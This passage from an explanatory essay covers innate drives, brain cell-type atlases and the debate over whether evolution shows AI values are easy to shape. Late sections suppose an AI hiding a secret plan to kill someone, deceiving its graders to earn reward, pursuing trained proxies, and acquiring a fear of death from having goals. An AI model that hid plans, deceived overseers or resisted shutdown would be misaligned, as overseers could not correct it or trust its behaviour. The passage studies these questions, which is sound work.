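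This would explain how similar learning machinery can produce different animals. A squirrel's steering subsystem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward gaining status. Byrnes admits this is oversimplified. A game-playing program likewise learns chess or Go depending on the reward it receives.

The steering subsystem can also act without learning, which is useful when an animal has to get something right the first time. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a swooping bird. The mouse's brainstem has a detector for such shapes that connects directly to a circuit for running away.

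The visual cortex couldn't serve as this detector. It might learn to recognise expanding dark shapes, but which of its neurons do so depends on the animal's experience, so no inherited wiring rule can specify them in advance. Byrnes concludes that the steering subsystem needs its own senses. For vision, it uses the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that receives input from the eyes.

The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both of Byrnes's subsystems, and insects seem to have them too. A fruit fly sends smells both to the mushroom body, where it learns associations, and to the lateral horn, which Byrnes places on the steering side. His scheme resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, but he rejects that theory's claim that evolution stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one.

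### Where the brain keeps its cell types

If evolution built the steering subsystem out of many special-purpose circuits, the subsystem should contain many kinds of neuron. Researchers can now test this by measuring which genes are active in millions of individual cells and grouping similar cells. Atlases of the mouse brain made this way distinguish more than 5,000 cell types, according to NIMH's *The BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Workshop Day 1*.

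*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, 2026, not yet peer reviewed) reviews these atlases. Cell types are most diverse in the hypothalamus, thalamus, brainstem and pallidum, all deep in the brain, rather than in the cortex or cerebellum, where most of the neurons are. Different parts of the cortex contain largely the same types with modest local variations, whereas most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own. This surprised many neuroscientists, as one earlier estimate had put the number of types in the cortex alone at up to 1,000.

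Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law,

number of types = a × N^b

where N is the number of neurons in a region. In the learning subsystem b is well below 1, and in the steering subsystem it is above 1. If b were 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have 1.6 times as many types. If b were 1.2, it would have 16 times as many.

They propose that the learning subsystem grows by repeating a few general-purpose modules, while the steering subsystem grows by adding new types for new problems. One of their examples is swallowing, which requires a brainstem circuit to activate dozens of muscles in sequence while accounting for breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. They also point out that the human cortex is twice the size of a chimpanzee's after only 6 million years of separate evolution, which is easier to explain if it grew by copying the same parts.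 IEEE EMBS reports that a comparison of more than 570,000 cells from one region of the cortex in humans and four other primates also found the cell types largely unchanged.

### Why a reward might need its own kind of cell

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist, why a reward should need a special cell. Marblestone answered that an innate circuit needs a rule for connecting one particular group of neurons to another without learning. The most likely way to write such a rule is to give the groups different surface proteins, and neurons with different proteins count as different cell types. The cortex needs fewer of these protein labels because learning adjusts its connections later.

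Such rules take fairly little information to specify. A table recording whether each of 5,000 neuron types may connect to each other type has 25 million entries. At one bit per entry, it takes up about 3 megabytes, however many neurons there are of each type.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault was also puzzled at first that a cell type could represent something as abstract as a reward. His essay *Cell types*, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in 2026, starts from an observation by Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, that all basic rewards come from brain circuits, which the genome has to specify. Money, like the ice cream in Pope's example, gets its value only through learning, from rewards that already exist.

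If this is right, the diversity of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem partly reflects the brain's innate reward function. But the atlases count cell types without showing what they do, and other factors could explain much of the pattern.

Diversity of cell types may instead mark innate wiring of any sort. The retina has more than 60 types of neuron, and it serves vision, not reward. Many cell types in the brainstem may similarly serve breathing, swallowing and hormone release. Chen and Macosko include these functions in the steering subsystem, so this explanation doesn't contradict their framework, but it would mean that we can't measure how complicated the brain's rewards are by counting cell types.

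The thalamus fits this pattern less well. It is one of the regions with the most diverse cells, but Chen and Macosko don't list it as part of the steering subsystem, and Byrnes has counted it as part of the learning subsystem.

Development may also contribute to differences in gene activity between neurons. Brainstem neurons descend from many separate patches of embryonic tissue, and their active genes could still reflect that origin even when the neurons do the same job. A neuron's active genes also don't fully determine what it does. The Transmitter's *From genes to dynamics* notes that many neurons respond to several things at once, depending on the context.

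Counting cell types may also overstate how independent they are. University of Michigan's *How new discoveries about ‘ground plans’ for neurons could simplify brain, behavior* describes a 2026 study of instinctive behaviour in fruit flies that sorted neurons into broader groups by their shared structure and two sets of regulatory genes. If mammals have similar groups, evolution may have produced many cell types by varying a few ground plans.

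The best support for Chen and Macosko's proposal comes from experiments such as those on thirst, in which cells with a known genetic identity produce one specific drive. The BRAIN Initiative reports that researchers looking for the neurons behind instincts in mice found cell types that exist only in males or only in females. Such cases cover only a small fraction of the thousands of cell types.

### Attaching an instinct to an idea

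An inherited detector can respond only to simple cues. *Visually inexperienced chicks exhibit spontaneous preference for biological motion patterns* (Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato, 2005) shows how simple these cues can be. Chicks were hatched in darkness, and the first thing they saw was a display of moving points of light. They preferred to approach points that moved like the body of a walking animal. The preference extended to points that moved like a cat, so it wasn't specific to hens.

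A preference for anything that walks would be a poor guide on its own, but chicks also imprint, learning the appearance of the first thing they follow, which in nature is nearly always their mother. The genome only has to supply a crude cue and a learning rule, and the chick's surroundings supply the rest. Human newborns similarly pay special attention to faces. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman built a computer model that starts from a simple cue of this kind, one object setting another in motion. The model uses this cue to learn what hands look like, and then uses hands to learn where people are looking.

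Drives that depend on abstract concepts are harder for a genome to specify. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. No inherited circuit can detect an important scientist. The concept exists only as a pattern of activity in the learning subsystem, in a location the genome couldn't have specified.

Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one belongs to the learning subsystem and learns to predict one particular signal in the steering subsystem. With a spider, it would work like this:

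1. The superior colliculus detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, and neurons in the steering subsystem trigger a flinch.
2. An assessor for flinching receives input from many neurons in the cortex, including some that stand for spiders.
3. The flinch serves as the correct answer. The assessor strengthens its connections from neurons that were active just before the flinch, and weakens those that turn out not to predict it.
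4. Later, someone says "There's a spider on your back." The words activate the spider neurons, the assessor predicts a flinch, and its output sets off some of the same innate reactions.

A textbook learning rule shows how the third step could work. Let x be 1 when a cortical neuron is active and 0 when it isn't, let w be the strength of its connection to the assessor, and let s be 1 if a flinch follows and 0 otherwise. The assessor's prediction is the sum of w × x over all its inputs, and after each event every connection changes by

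η × (s − prediction) × x

where η is the learning rate. Suppose all connections start at zero and η is 0.3. A spider in the kitchen causes a flinch, so the "spider" and "kitchen" connections both rise to 0.3. On a visit to the kitchen without a spider, the prediction of 0.3 is wrong, and the "kitchen" connection falls to 0.21. After a spider in the garden, the "spider" connection rises to 0.51. With more experience, "spider" approaches 1 and "kitchen" approaches 0.

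The rule does not refer to spiders. The genome specifies the flinch, the cue that first triggers it, and the assessor, while experience determines which concept the flinch attaches to. Marblestone writes in an essay for Asterisk that there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, for signals such as goosebumps, crying and laughter. Each has its own error signal, so the brain would learn from far more than a single scalar reward.

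The steering subsystem can then use the assessors' predictions to calculate rewards. This lets an innate rule such as "being about to flinch is bad" apply to spider-infested rooms that no ancestor saw.

### A worked case: laughter

Byrnes analyses one instinct in detail in *A Theory of Laughter*. He starts from the common view that laughter is a signal of play. Play-fighting lets young animals practise for real fights, and a signal that means "this isn't serious" makes the play less likely to turn into a real fight. Dogs signal play by bowing, and rats by chirping at a pitch too high for people to hear.

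He proposes that a group of neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem triggers laughter when two conditions hold at once:

- some innate signals indicate that the stakes are high, such as those that raise the heart rate;
- stronger signals indicate that the situation is in fact safe.

Tickling meets both conditions. Touch on a vulnerable part of the body, such as the neck, causes a startle reaction, while the company of friends signals safety. People can't tickle themselves because their own movements don't startle them. If the tickling becomes too intense, the startle reaction overwhelms the signal of safety and the fun stops.

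At first, only physical events trigger these signals. As a child grows, assessors learn which thoughts predict the signals, so a breach of etiquette can eventually cause the same mild alarm as a lunge at the ribs. An assessor for laughter learns which situations have led to laughter. The same innate rule can then respond to a joke, although no gene specifies anything about jokes.

Byrnes suspects that a joke produces the two signals through two thoughts in quick succession. People can switch between thoughts several times a second, but bodily arousal takes a second or two to fade, so alarm from one thought can overlap with reassurance from the next. He also notes that most laughter in conversation has nothing to do with jokes. In one set of observations, only 10% to 20% of the remarks just before a laugh were remotely funny.

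The theory is easy to adjust when it fails. Byrnes included a third condition, that the animal must be in company, but dropped it after an autistic reader said it didn't match their experience. He accepts that readers may call the theory unfalsifiable, since he can always answer an apparent counterexample by saying that other signals interfered or that "safe" isn't quite the right word.

### How much of this anyone has tested

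Some evidence about laughter favours an innate circuit. Rats without a cortex play much as other rats do, though Byrnes found no direct measurements of whether they still laugh. Marblestone writes that researchers have found the laughter circuits in tickled rats. Byrnes is more cautious, because although a 2023 study located a brainstem area associated with rat laughter, he can't identify the neurons that would combine the two conditions.

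The best candidate was a small cluster of neurons in the hypothalamus called the parvafox nucleus. Destroying it reduced laughter in rodents more than tenfold, but other experiments link it to defence, and the damage may have spread to nearby cells. Byrnes suggests tracing connections backwards from the area in the brainstem to find the neurons that control it.

An experiment on salt provides better evidence for assessors. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to shy away from the lever. The experimenters then made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it before tasting the salt again.

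If the rats had learned only that the lever was bad, they should have kept avoiding it until they tasted salt and liked it. They must have learned something more specific, such as that the lever predicts a salty taste, which an innate signal of salt shortage could then turn from bad to good. Byrnes discusses the case in *Inner alignment in salt starved rats*. An assessor that predicts the taste of salt would explain the result, but so would a general model of the world that the rat consults before it acts, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

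Marblestone also cites songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorised song than expected, and these error signals fade when the bird sings to a potential mate. So a brain can calculate rewards from something it has learned, and can change the calculation depending on the situation. But song is a specialised skill that may have dedicated circuits, so this example doesn't show that shame or friendship works the same way.

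Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body. Many separate assessors would need this sort of anatomy, although a fly's associations between smells and food are very different from human concepts.

Marblestone himself calls Byrnes's ideas "very speculative" and far from validated in their details. Nobody has yet identified a complete assessor in a mammal and followed it from an innate signal to a learned concept and back. One difficulty is that, according to a proposal from the policy institute IFP, neuroscientists haven't mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. Its authors want $150 million to map the brains of five animals with contrasting social instincts, including prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, and naked mole-rats, which live in colonies with a queen. Both authors work for organisations that develop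 such projects, so they have an interest in the outcome. A map would show whether the steering subsystem sends separate signals to many predictors, but researchers would still have to record from those predictors while an animal learns.

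## What innate drives show about the information needed

Mice run from dark shapes that expand overhead, parents of many species protect their young, and nearly all people care what others think of them. The genome's whole contribution to these motives fits in 750 megabytes, and probably in a small fraction of that. The sufficiency argument uses this fact as a reason for optimism about AI:

1. Animals reliably acquire specific motives from a very small inherited specification.
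2. Shaping what a system values therefore takes few bits.
3. Developers have a much richer channel than evolution had, so they should be able to do at least as well.

Belrose's argument from innate drives uses empathy and parental instinct as examples. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested another in November 2025. He said the brainstem has a directive like "mate with somebody who's more successful" but can't tell what success means in the modern world, so the cortex works that out and pursues success on its behalf. He wondered whether this counts as successful alignment.

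Byrnes has guessed, with low confidence, that a reasonably complete description of the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines of pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program. He thinks describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions of lines. At 40 characters a line and eight bits a character, 3,000 lines come to 120 kilobytes. That is 1.6% of Yudkowsky's figure for the brain's genetic wiring, but about ten times the most that 100,000 preference choices can convey.

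Some optimists give an even lower estimate, noting that picking the kindest of a thousand people takes only about ten bits of selection. But this selects only among people who already exist, and it requires someone who can rank them by kindness.

A short specification also depends on what the rest of the system supplies. In the late 1980s the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby pointed out that a genome can leave out anything a child's surroundings will reliably provide. It doesn't need to describe space or gravity, because every child experiences them. The few bits in a genome are enough only with a particular kind of brain and a predictable childhood.

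### Concepts without a fixed address

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a genome can't directly specify motives that involve learned concepts. He starts with the example of developers who want an AI to value trees, and who try to give it a goal that counts the trees in its own model of the world. That model doesn't exist before training. Nobody knows which parts of the network will come to represent trees, or how, so nobody can write a program to count the trees.

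The same obstacle applies to a genome. A person's concept of death forms through learning, in neurons that differ from one brain to the next, so no inherited wiring rule can connect exactly those neurons to a circuit for fear. Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of seeking power, cheating on a partner or having lower status than someone else. The senses are different because the cells of the retina end up in predictable places, so a genome could specify a detector for cute faces that takes input from the eyes and triggers a reward.

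The genome contains almost no information about where the concept of death will form in a brain, because that depends on experiences the individual hasn't had yet. The neurons that represent death in one brain represent something else in the next, so a list of them in the genome would be useless. The size of the genome has little to do with this obstacle, since 34 bits are enough to identify any single neuron in the cortex and about 4 kilobytes are enough to list a thousand.

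Even if concepts form in roughly the same place in most people, Turner argues that a circuit checking that place for thoughts about other people would fail in people blind from birth, because their cortex develops very differently. He infers that no such circuit explains why people care about each other. His subjective estimate of the chance that evolution had found some other workaround was first below 4%, then 8%, and then 3%.

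Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

- It is possible to locate learned concepts in a mind, and the genome does it.
- The genome does it, but in a way that AI developers can't copy.
- The genome can't directly address most of the concepts that matter to people.

He thinks the genome most likely can't locate concepts. In that case, even strong, specific values, such as love for one's family, must grow out of simple rewards and general learning rules, and alignment researchers should study how. If the genome does locate concepts, researchers would want to know the method, which would make little difference to their work only if they couldn't copy it.

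Critics reply that Turner overlooks the machinery that existed before the cortex. Organisms without neurons find food and avoid danger, so genomes were specifying fairly complex goals long before brains could form concepts. When learning areas evolved, they received signals from these older systems as well as from the eyes and ears. In the case of hunger, older circuits estimate how short of food the body is, and the learning areas receive the result as a sensation. The genome can then make "not hungry" a goal, while the brain learns what bread is and where to buy it. One critic thinks sex and love for family could work the same way.

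Turner accepts that evolution had such signals to build on. He allows that some ancestor with a simpler model of the world may have evolved a food detector that later species inherited. But he doubts that anyone knows the genome can access abstract concepts this way, and he doesn't see how signals from inside the body make love for family easier to specify.

Another critic thinks evolution did solve the problem, by using an innate cue to pick out a learned concept, as when a chick imprints on its mother. Suppose a young animal has learned 1,000 concepts, each active half the time and independently of the others, and has an innate cue that is on exactly when its mother is present. At any moment, a wrong concept has an even chance of matching the cue. After ten such moments, about one wrong concept will still have matched every time, and after twenty, the chance that any has is about one in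 a thousand. Picking one concept out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, all of which came from the animal's experience, while the genome supplied the cue and a rule for comparing it with the concepts.

However, if the mother is always in the nest, "mother" and "nest" match the cue equally well, and more of the same experience will not distinguish them. The genome does not have to describe or locate the concept that a drive becomes attached to, but it must specify a cue that reliably accompanies that concept.

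### Heritable values

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to shard theory, Turner and Pope's account of how people develop their values by learning from crude innate rewards. He considers it a new version of the blank slate, the view that nearly everything in the mind comes from experience.

Miller points out that a genome does not need to locate the concept of death in a finished brain, because selection favours genes whose carriers avoid dying. He argues that Turner's reasoning, if sound, would also rule out the evolution of hearts and spines. Jumping spiders have backward-facing eyes that detect predators, and Miller counts these eyes as a fear of death built into the body.

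Turner agrees that selection favours animals that avoid death, so this objection mostly doesn't address Turner's argument, which is about what the favoured genes build. Genes can build a spine without connecting it to anything the animal will learn, but a circuit that responds only to the thought of death has to be connected to something learned. The spider's eyes detect approaching animals from simple cues.

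Miller also objects on empirical grounds. A 2015 review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits found that genetic differences accounted for 49% of the variation on average, while growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect. Miller lists studies that find heritable differences in food preferences, moral judgements and religiousness. Political values are about 40% heritable.

Heritability has an exact meaning here:

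h² = V_G / V_P

Heritability in the technical sense is V_G/V_P, where V_P is the variance of a trait in a population and V_G is the part of that variance due to genetic differences. Gamma and Liebrenz's *Rethinking heritability* distinguishes this concept from a more common biological one. Technical heritability can be near zero for a trait that genes build. For example, the number of eyes a person has is hardly heritable, because most people who lack an eye lost it through injury or disease. Heritability can also be high for a trait that no gene describes. Miller himself writes that behaviour genetics explains why people differ, not how a trait develops.

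In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that learned preferences should be heritable, because people who inherit different reward functions will gradually settle on the friends, jobs and opinions that suit those rewards. Byrnes also uses this to explain why the heritability of behaviour tends to rise with age. For example, a sheltered child whose innate rewards would make authoritarian politics attractive can't become an authoritarian before encountering the idea.

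Byrnes explains the weak influence of parents similarly. A child may hear praise a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and may not enjoy it. A child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding may get that reward 3,000 times a day, each time for exactly the thought that produced it. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how innate reward could give a child more information than praise does over the same childhood.

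Genes can also affect values through the body. A reader of Byrnes's post adds that someone whose genes make them small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people, and may learn to be anxious without inheriting any circuit for anxiety. Twin studies usually compare people within one culture, so they can't detect the values that everyone in it has absorbed. American attitudes to gay marriage changed within a few decades, too fast for genetic change to explain.

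Miller's evidence partly supports the sufficiency argument, because it shows that small genetic differences can shift complicated values, though not that they can shift them precisely. Most variants affect several traits, so breeding for one opinion would change others too. Like Miller, Byrnes rejects the word "crude". He considers the innate rewards intricate, which means that the inherited specification could be short without being simple.

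### Sutskever's puzzle

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a similar problem in the November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He finds it easy to imagine how evolution made animals want food with a certain smell. A smell is a chemical, so genes only have to connect the smell sensor to the dopamine neurons. No sensor detects social standing, so a large part of the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information. Yet people care about it very reliably, even those with serious emotional problems. Sutskever knows of no good hypothesis for how evolution achieved this.

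Sutskever considered whether evolution used location. Most regions of the cortex are in about the same place in everyone, so a genome could attach reward to activity at certain coordinates. The host objected, as Turner had, that other senses take over the visual areas in people born blind. Sutskever agreed and gave a stronger counterexample. Some children have half of their brain removed, and all the usual regions then end up in the remaining half. If regions can move that far, fixed coordinates can't explain the desire.

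Sutskever thinks these social desires evolved recently, and he is puzzled partly by how quickly that happened. He may be wrong about the timing, since Miller holds that most fundamental human values are common to most mammals, which would have given evolution far longer to produce them.

Patel later presented his interview with Marblestone as an answer to the puzzle. Marblestone relied on Byrnes's theory of innate signals and the Thought Assessors that learn to predict them. If the theory is right, the genome has to specify only some simple cues of acceptance and rejection, perhaps smiles, tones of voice or touch, and the child's growing concept of social standing becomes associated with them. But nobody has shown which cues do this, so the theory only outlines a possible answer so far.

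### Short messages that are hard to find

Even if a drive for social standing took only 40 bits to specify, it could still be very hard to discover. A thief who doesn't know a lock's 40-bit code has to search about a trillion combinations. If the lock clicked whenever one more binary digit was right, the thief would need at most 40 tests. The sufficiency argument is based on the number of bits needed to specify the drive, but how hard the drive is to find depends on the feedback during the search.

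Evolution got its feedback from deaths and failures to breed. Miller describes an animal's innate rewards as a guess about what will help it reproduce. An animal with a bad guess gets better at doing harmful things as it learns. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this with creatures that each had two neural networks, one to choose actions and one to judge situations. Genes fixed the judging network for life, and the action network learned from the judging network's output. According to Miller, the judging networks of the first generations rewarded mostly stupid things, such as running towards predators, and good ones took many generations to evolve.

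Miller thinks the amount of trial and error evolution needed should make people cautious about aligning AI. Byrnes replies that evolution solves every problem by a huge amount of trial and error, whether a human engineer would find it straightforward or extraordinarily hard, so the number of trials is not evidence of how hard a problem is. He agrees that there may be no shortcut to good reward functions, but considers the question open.

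Byrnes's reply also weakens the sufficiency argument. If evolution's many trials don't show that the problem is hard, its eventual success shows only that a short specification exists for brains like ours, not that the problem is easy. Unlike evolution, developers can plan, but Turner points out that they will have very few tries at building human-level AI.

The evidence also comes only from drives that worked. Suppose 1,000 motives would have helped our ancestors and evolution produced only 50 of them. Biologists would find 50 dependable drives and no trace of the other 950. In Turner's invented example, frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly. If the undercurrent has no visible sign, selection may be unable to give frogs an innate fear of it, but an observer would see their many other instincts and never notice the gap. Miller treats extinction itself as a sign of misaligned drives,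 noting that almost all vertebrate species disappear within a million years. This surely exaggerates the failures, since changes in climate, new diseases and better competitors also destroy species whose drives had served them well.

Even the successful drives are proxies for reproduction, and they can stop promoting it when conditions change. The usual example is contraception, which lets people have sex without reproducing. Many people also extend parental care to cats, which does nothing for their own genes. Most owners wouldn't call this a failure, but it is one by the standard of reproduction. Similarly, an AI trained on proxies can fail to do what its developers intended even when its behaviour satisfies the drives it learned.

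### If a few bits are enough

The sufficiency argument conflicts with the argument from bandwidth, as Belrose's version showed. Optimists say evolution didn't make people want as many descendants as possible because selection transmits so little information. But if a few bits are enough for dependable empathy, it isn't clear why a desire for descendants should need many more, and the gap between selection and gradient descent explains less than optimists assume. If specific values instead require a lot of information, innate drives give little reason for reassurance.

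Miller's explanation hardly involves bandwidth. He thinks an animal trying to maximise its own reproduction would do worse than one with many specific drives, because the available signs of future success are too unreliable and learning from them would be too slow. He also thinks other animals could exploit such a general goal, and the animal could fool itself. If he is right, animals lack this goal because selection never favoured it, not because evolution failed to transmit it.

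The optimists' best reply is that different goals need different kinds of information. A genome can specify simple cues, but not arbitrary concepts.

| Goal | Innate cue | What people probably inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Eating sugar | Taste receptors | A liking for sweetness |
| Being well regarded | Perhaps smiles, voices and touch | Rewards that attach to a learned concept |
| Avoiding death | None for death itself | Fears of particular dangers, such as heights |
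| Having many great-grandchildren | None | Sexual desire and care for children |

This would explain how a narrow channel produced reliable empathy but no desire for great-grandchildren. Developers don't depend on innate cues, because they can give a network examples of any concept they can recognise themselves.

The reply removes the contradiction, but it changes the optimists' claim. The developers' advantage is now their ability to refer to learned concepts, which a count of bits doesn't measure. A genome a million times larger would still contain no information about where a particular brain will store the concept of death. The reply also depends on Turner being at least roughly right. If older circuits do give the genome access to abstract concepts, evolution was less restricted than the optimists' argument requires.

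Most people come to fear death anyway. Their innate fears of pain and danger may attach to the concept once they learn it. Another proposal is that the fear follows from having any goals at all, because a dead person can't pursue them. A motive that arises this way needs no bits of its own in the genome. An AI with goals could also acquire such a motive without its developers specifying it.

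## Does finer credit assignment give finer control over values?

A genome can't change after conception, so evolution has to rely on inherited cues and rules, but developers can keep correcting a network's weights while it learns. Pope and Belrose think this lets developers shape an AI's motives directly. Yudkowsky starts from the same difference but expects motives unlike any human's.

### Correcting a learner while it learns

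In Pope's two-level account, selection sets up the brain's learning rules and rewards, and each animal learns from them. Selection doesn't correct the animal if it learns something that harms its fitness. If someone decides never to have children, their genes become slightly rarer in the next generation, but nothing corrects their brain.

He argues that a developer could repeat evolution's failure only by building a learner whose training objective doesn't mention human values, giving it about a billion times as much optimisation as the process that built it, and then leaving it unsupervised. He thinks no sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about performance. One method of two-level training used 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner level as on the outer one. Later work removed almost all of the inner level and got about the same results.

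Pope also argues that a modern person is a new training run on different data, because every brain learns from scratch. He therefore rejects the usual lesson from contraception, that evolution trained humans in one environment and they then misbehaved in another. In his view, we should predict an AI's motives from its data and rewards, which developers choose, since rewarding an action in one situation mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. He is less confident about AI systems that refine their own training data, because feedback loops could move them away from human values, but he considers the risk manageable.

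This account is convincing as long as most of the learning happens under the developers' control. Critics point out that a language model also learns within a conversation, without any change to its weights, so the weights could correspond to the genome and the conversation to a lifetime. The analogy is loose, but an AI that did much of its learning after training would undermine Pope's argument.

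Byrnes expects AI of that kind. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he notes that a person who spends ten minutes on a hard question changes their brain as they think, and needs the changes from the first five minutes to make progress in the next five. If an AI worked like this, a safety test would apply only to the system as it was when tested. Belrose replies in the comments that developers can include such learning in their tests, and can also interrupt an AI's reasoning, make it explain itself in human language, or restore an earlier copy.

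### What happens to an idle motive

In "AI is easy to control", Belrose and Pope argue that gradient descent would tend to remove an AI's secret plan to kill someone, because it could rebuild the circuits behind the plan into ones that improve performance. They add that if we could observe and modify everything in a human brain, we could calculate exactly which changes to its synapses would produce a desired change in behaviour.

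One objection is that developers have the weights but don't understand them. In a comment on *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Pope answered that the argument is about optimisation with access to the weights and has almost nothing to do with understanding. He thinks such optimisation gives better control even to someone who has no idea how the network works.

The small network used earlier shows when this is right. Its output was 3 and its target was 5, so the loss changed with the output at a rate of −2. Suppose the network has a neuron that takes part in a secret plan. The neuron has a value of 1 on this example, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the output. The derivative for that weight is −2 × 1 = −2, and a step size of 0.1 raises the weight to 0.2. The neuron now affects the output, so the next backward pass also changes its incoming weights. Gradient descent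 has begun to repurpose the neuron, even though nobody knows about the plan.

But if the neuron is inactive on every training example, all its derivatives are zero and the plan survives. An active neuron can also survive if its activity has no consistent relation to the network's errors, because the corrections then cancel. Many developers shrink all the weights slightly at every step, which would eventually erode an unused circuit. But if each step removes one part in 100,000, halving a weight takes about 69,000 steps.

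Sam Marks, another commenter on Byrnes's post, accepts a moderate version of the argument. He thinks a system trained by gradient descent is probably less able than an evolved one to keep thoughts that don't help it earn reward. But he worries that the system may earn reward by deceiving the people who grade its answers. Gradient descent would then refine the deception rather than remove it.

### A desire that lasts for years

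Byrnes's counterexample is a person who has a secret desire for years without acting on it. The person thinks millions of thoughts in that time, but their brain doesn't necessarily overwrite the desire. He infers that the argument about secret plans fails for human brains. He guesses that it fails because brains edit desires mainly by temporal difference learning, which he considers much cruder than gradient descent.

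In temporal difference learning, the learner predicts how much reward will follow from its present situation and corrects the prediction a moment later. The correction is proportional to

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where V is the predicted reward, r is the reward that has just arrived, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. In the simplest version, V changes only for situations the learner has been in. Someone who longs to sail around the world but never leaves port gets no correction to the prediction that sailing would be wonderful.

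In this example the desire lasts because no experience tests it, not because the learning rule is crude. Gradient descent wouldn't change it either if no training example involved sailing. The example therefore supports Byrnes's doubt about secret plans but not his explanation. His explanation matters more for a desire that keeps affecting behaviour and causing small losses, since backpropagation can trace these losses to particular weights, while δ is a single number.

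Belrose finds the example confusing. She asks why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how we know that it isn't doing so. Her reply is fair if Byrnes means that brains ought to remove such desires but fail to. But it also weakens her own case, because a training signal may be no more likely than a brain's reward system to remove a motive that never affects the score.

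Byrnes and Belrose also disagree about how far the argument extends. Byrnes wants Belrose and Pope to disavow their essay if the most powerful AI turns out to learn differently from current language models. Belrose denies that the argument depends on language models and thinks it holds wherever developers align an AI by optimising its weights directly.

### Do gradients "directly mold" circuits?

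In a simple model, selection follows the gradient of fitness on average, much as gradient descent follows the gradient of a loss. Some optimists argue that the two still differ in the way that matters for alignment. Selection acts on genes, which influence what an animal learns, then what it does, and finally how many offspring it leaves. Each stage adds what they call slack. In their view, gradient descent has no such slack by default, so developers who control the data and rewards can "directly mold" a network's circuits.

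The chain rule gives slack a more exact meaning. Let F be fitness, g the strength of a gene's effect, and w_i the strength of each synapse in the adult brain. Then

dF/dg = Σ (∂F/∂w_i) × (dw_i/dg)

Suppose a gene makes sweetness more rewarding. Animals that carry it learn a stronger taste for ripe fruit, which adds 3 to fitness, and for a sweet but poisonous berry, which subtracts 2. Selection acts only on the net effect of +1, so the gene spreads and both tastes grow stronger. A process that could adjust each synapse separately would strengthen the taste for fruit and weaken the taste for the berry.

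The defender of the equivalence thinks "directly mold" is much too strong. When developers train on human preferences, a learned reward model stands between people's choices and the network, much as innate reward circuits stand between evolution and the learning brain. According to Byrnes, though, the reward model approximates adult preferences, such as a sense of humour, while an innate drive is more like the odd mixture of bodily signals that he thinks triggers laughter. Developers can therefore target adult preferences, which selection could reach only through learning.

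Another critic disputes the equivalence itself, because selection has a different pattern of noise from gradient descent and real populations split into separate lineages. The defender considers these differences minor, since practical versions of gradient descent also differ in step size.

Both sides can be right, because the equivalence concerns the direction in which the parameters move, while slack concerns which parameters move. But even with no slack between a score and the weights, the weights are still only indirectly connected to a motive.

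### The same bottleneck, the opposite conclusion

Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed why most children learn "don't steal" rather than "don't get caught stealing", and whether an AI might do the same. Yudkowsky's answer relies on the genomic bottleneck. Anything innate had to fit into 7.5 megabytes, by his estimate, and selection had to build it from what already existed.

His main example is empathy. Our ancestors already predicted each other's behaviour by imitating each other's brains with their own. An animal that benefits from exchanging favours also needs to know what others like, and it can find out by noticing how it feels during the imitation. A very simple circuit added to this older machinery makes the animal share some of the feeling, which produces concern for others. For example, a person winces when someone else drops a rock on their own foot.

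Yudkowsky compares moral upbringing to fur that grows thicker in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth but doesn't contain the design of a fur coat, and growing thick fur in response to cold takes more innate machinery than always having it. He thinks a good upbringing likewise works on children because they inherit the machinery it activates, so giving an AI the same upbringing wouldn't produce the same values.

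In the exchange, Yudkowsky contrasts a search through compact wiring algorithms with gradient descent on much larger networks, and concludes that nothing developers put into a loss function will produce humans. He doesn't quite claim that a small genome forces selection to find simple circuits while gradient descent on a huge network is under no such pressure. He also gives a reason unrelated to size, which is that human morality reflects a long contest between deceivers and those trying to detect them, in a world of imperfect reputations, and that neither side quite won.

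Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. A five-year-old who steals only when it seems safe will misjudge the risk and get caught, so the child may settle on "never steal" and never revise it. Yudkowsky replied that experimental psychology rules out a mind without innate instincts. For example, people are better at spotting cheats than at solving logically identical puzzles about letters and numbers. This is some evidence for innate machinery that deals with cheating, but Alexander's mechanism could still contribute. Another reader objected that the bottleneck explanation was a just-so story about differences that nobody had demonstrated.

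Alexander also asked whether an engineer could copy the brain's structure, give the copy the same experiences and get the same morals. Yudkowsky answered that a child's experiences aren't even in the right format for gradient descent. This objection applies if the copy is trained by gradient descent, but not if it learns by the brain's own rules.

### Trained networks also favour simple rules

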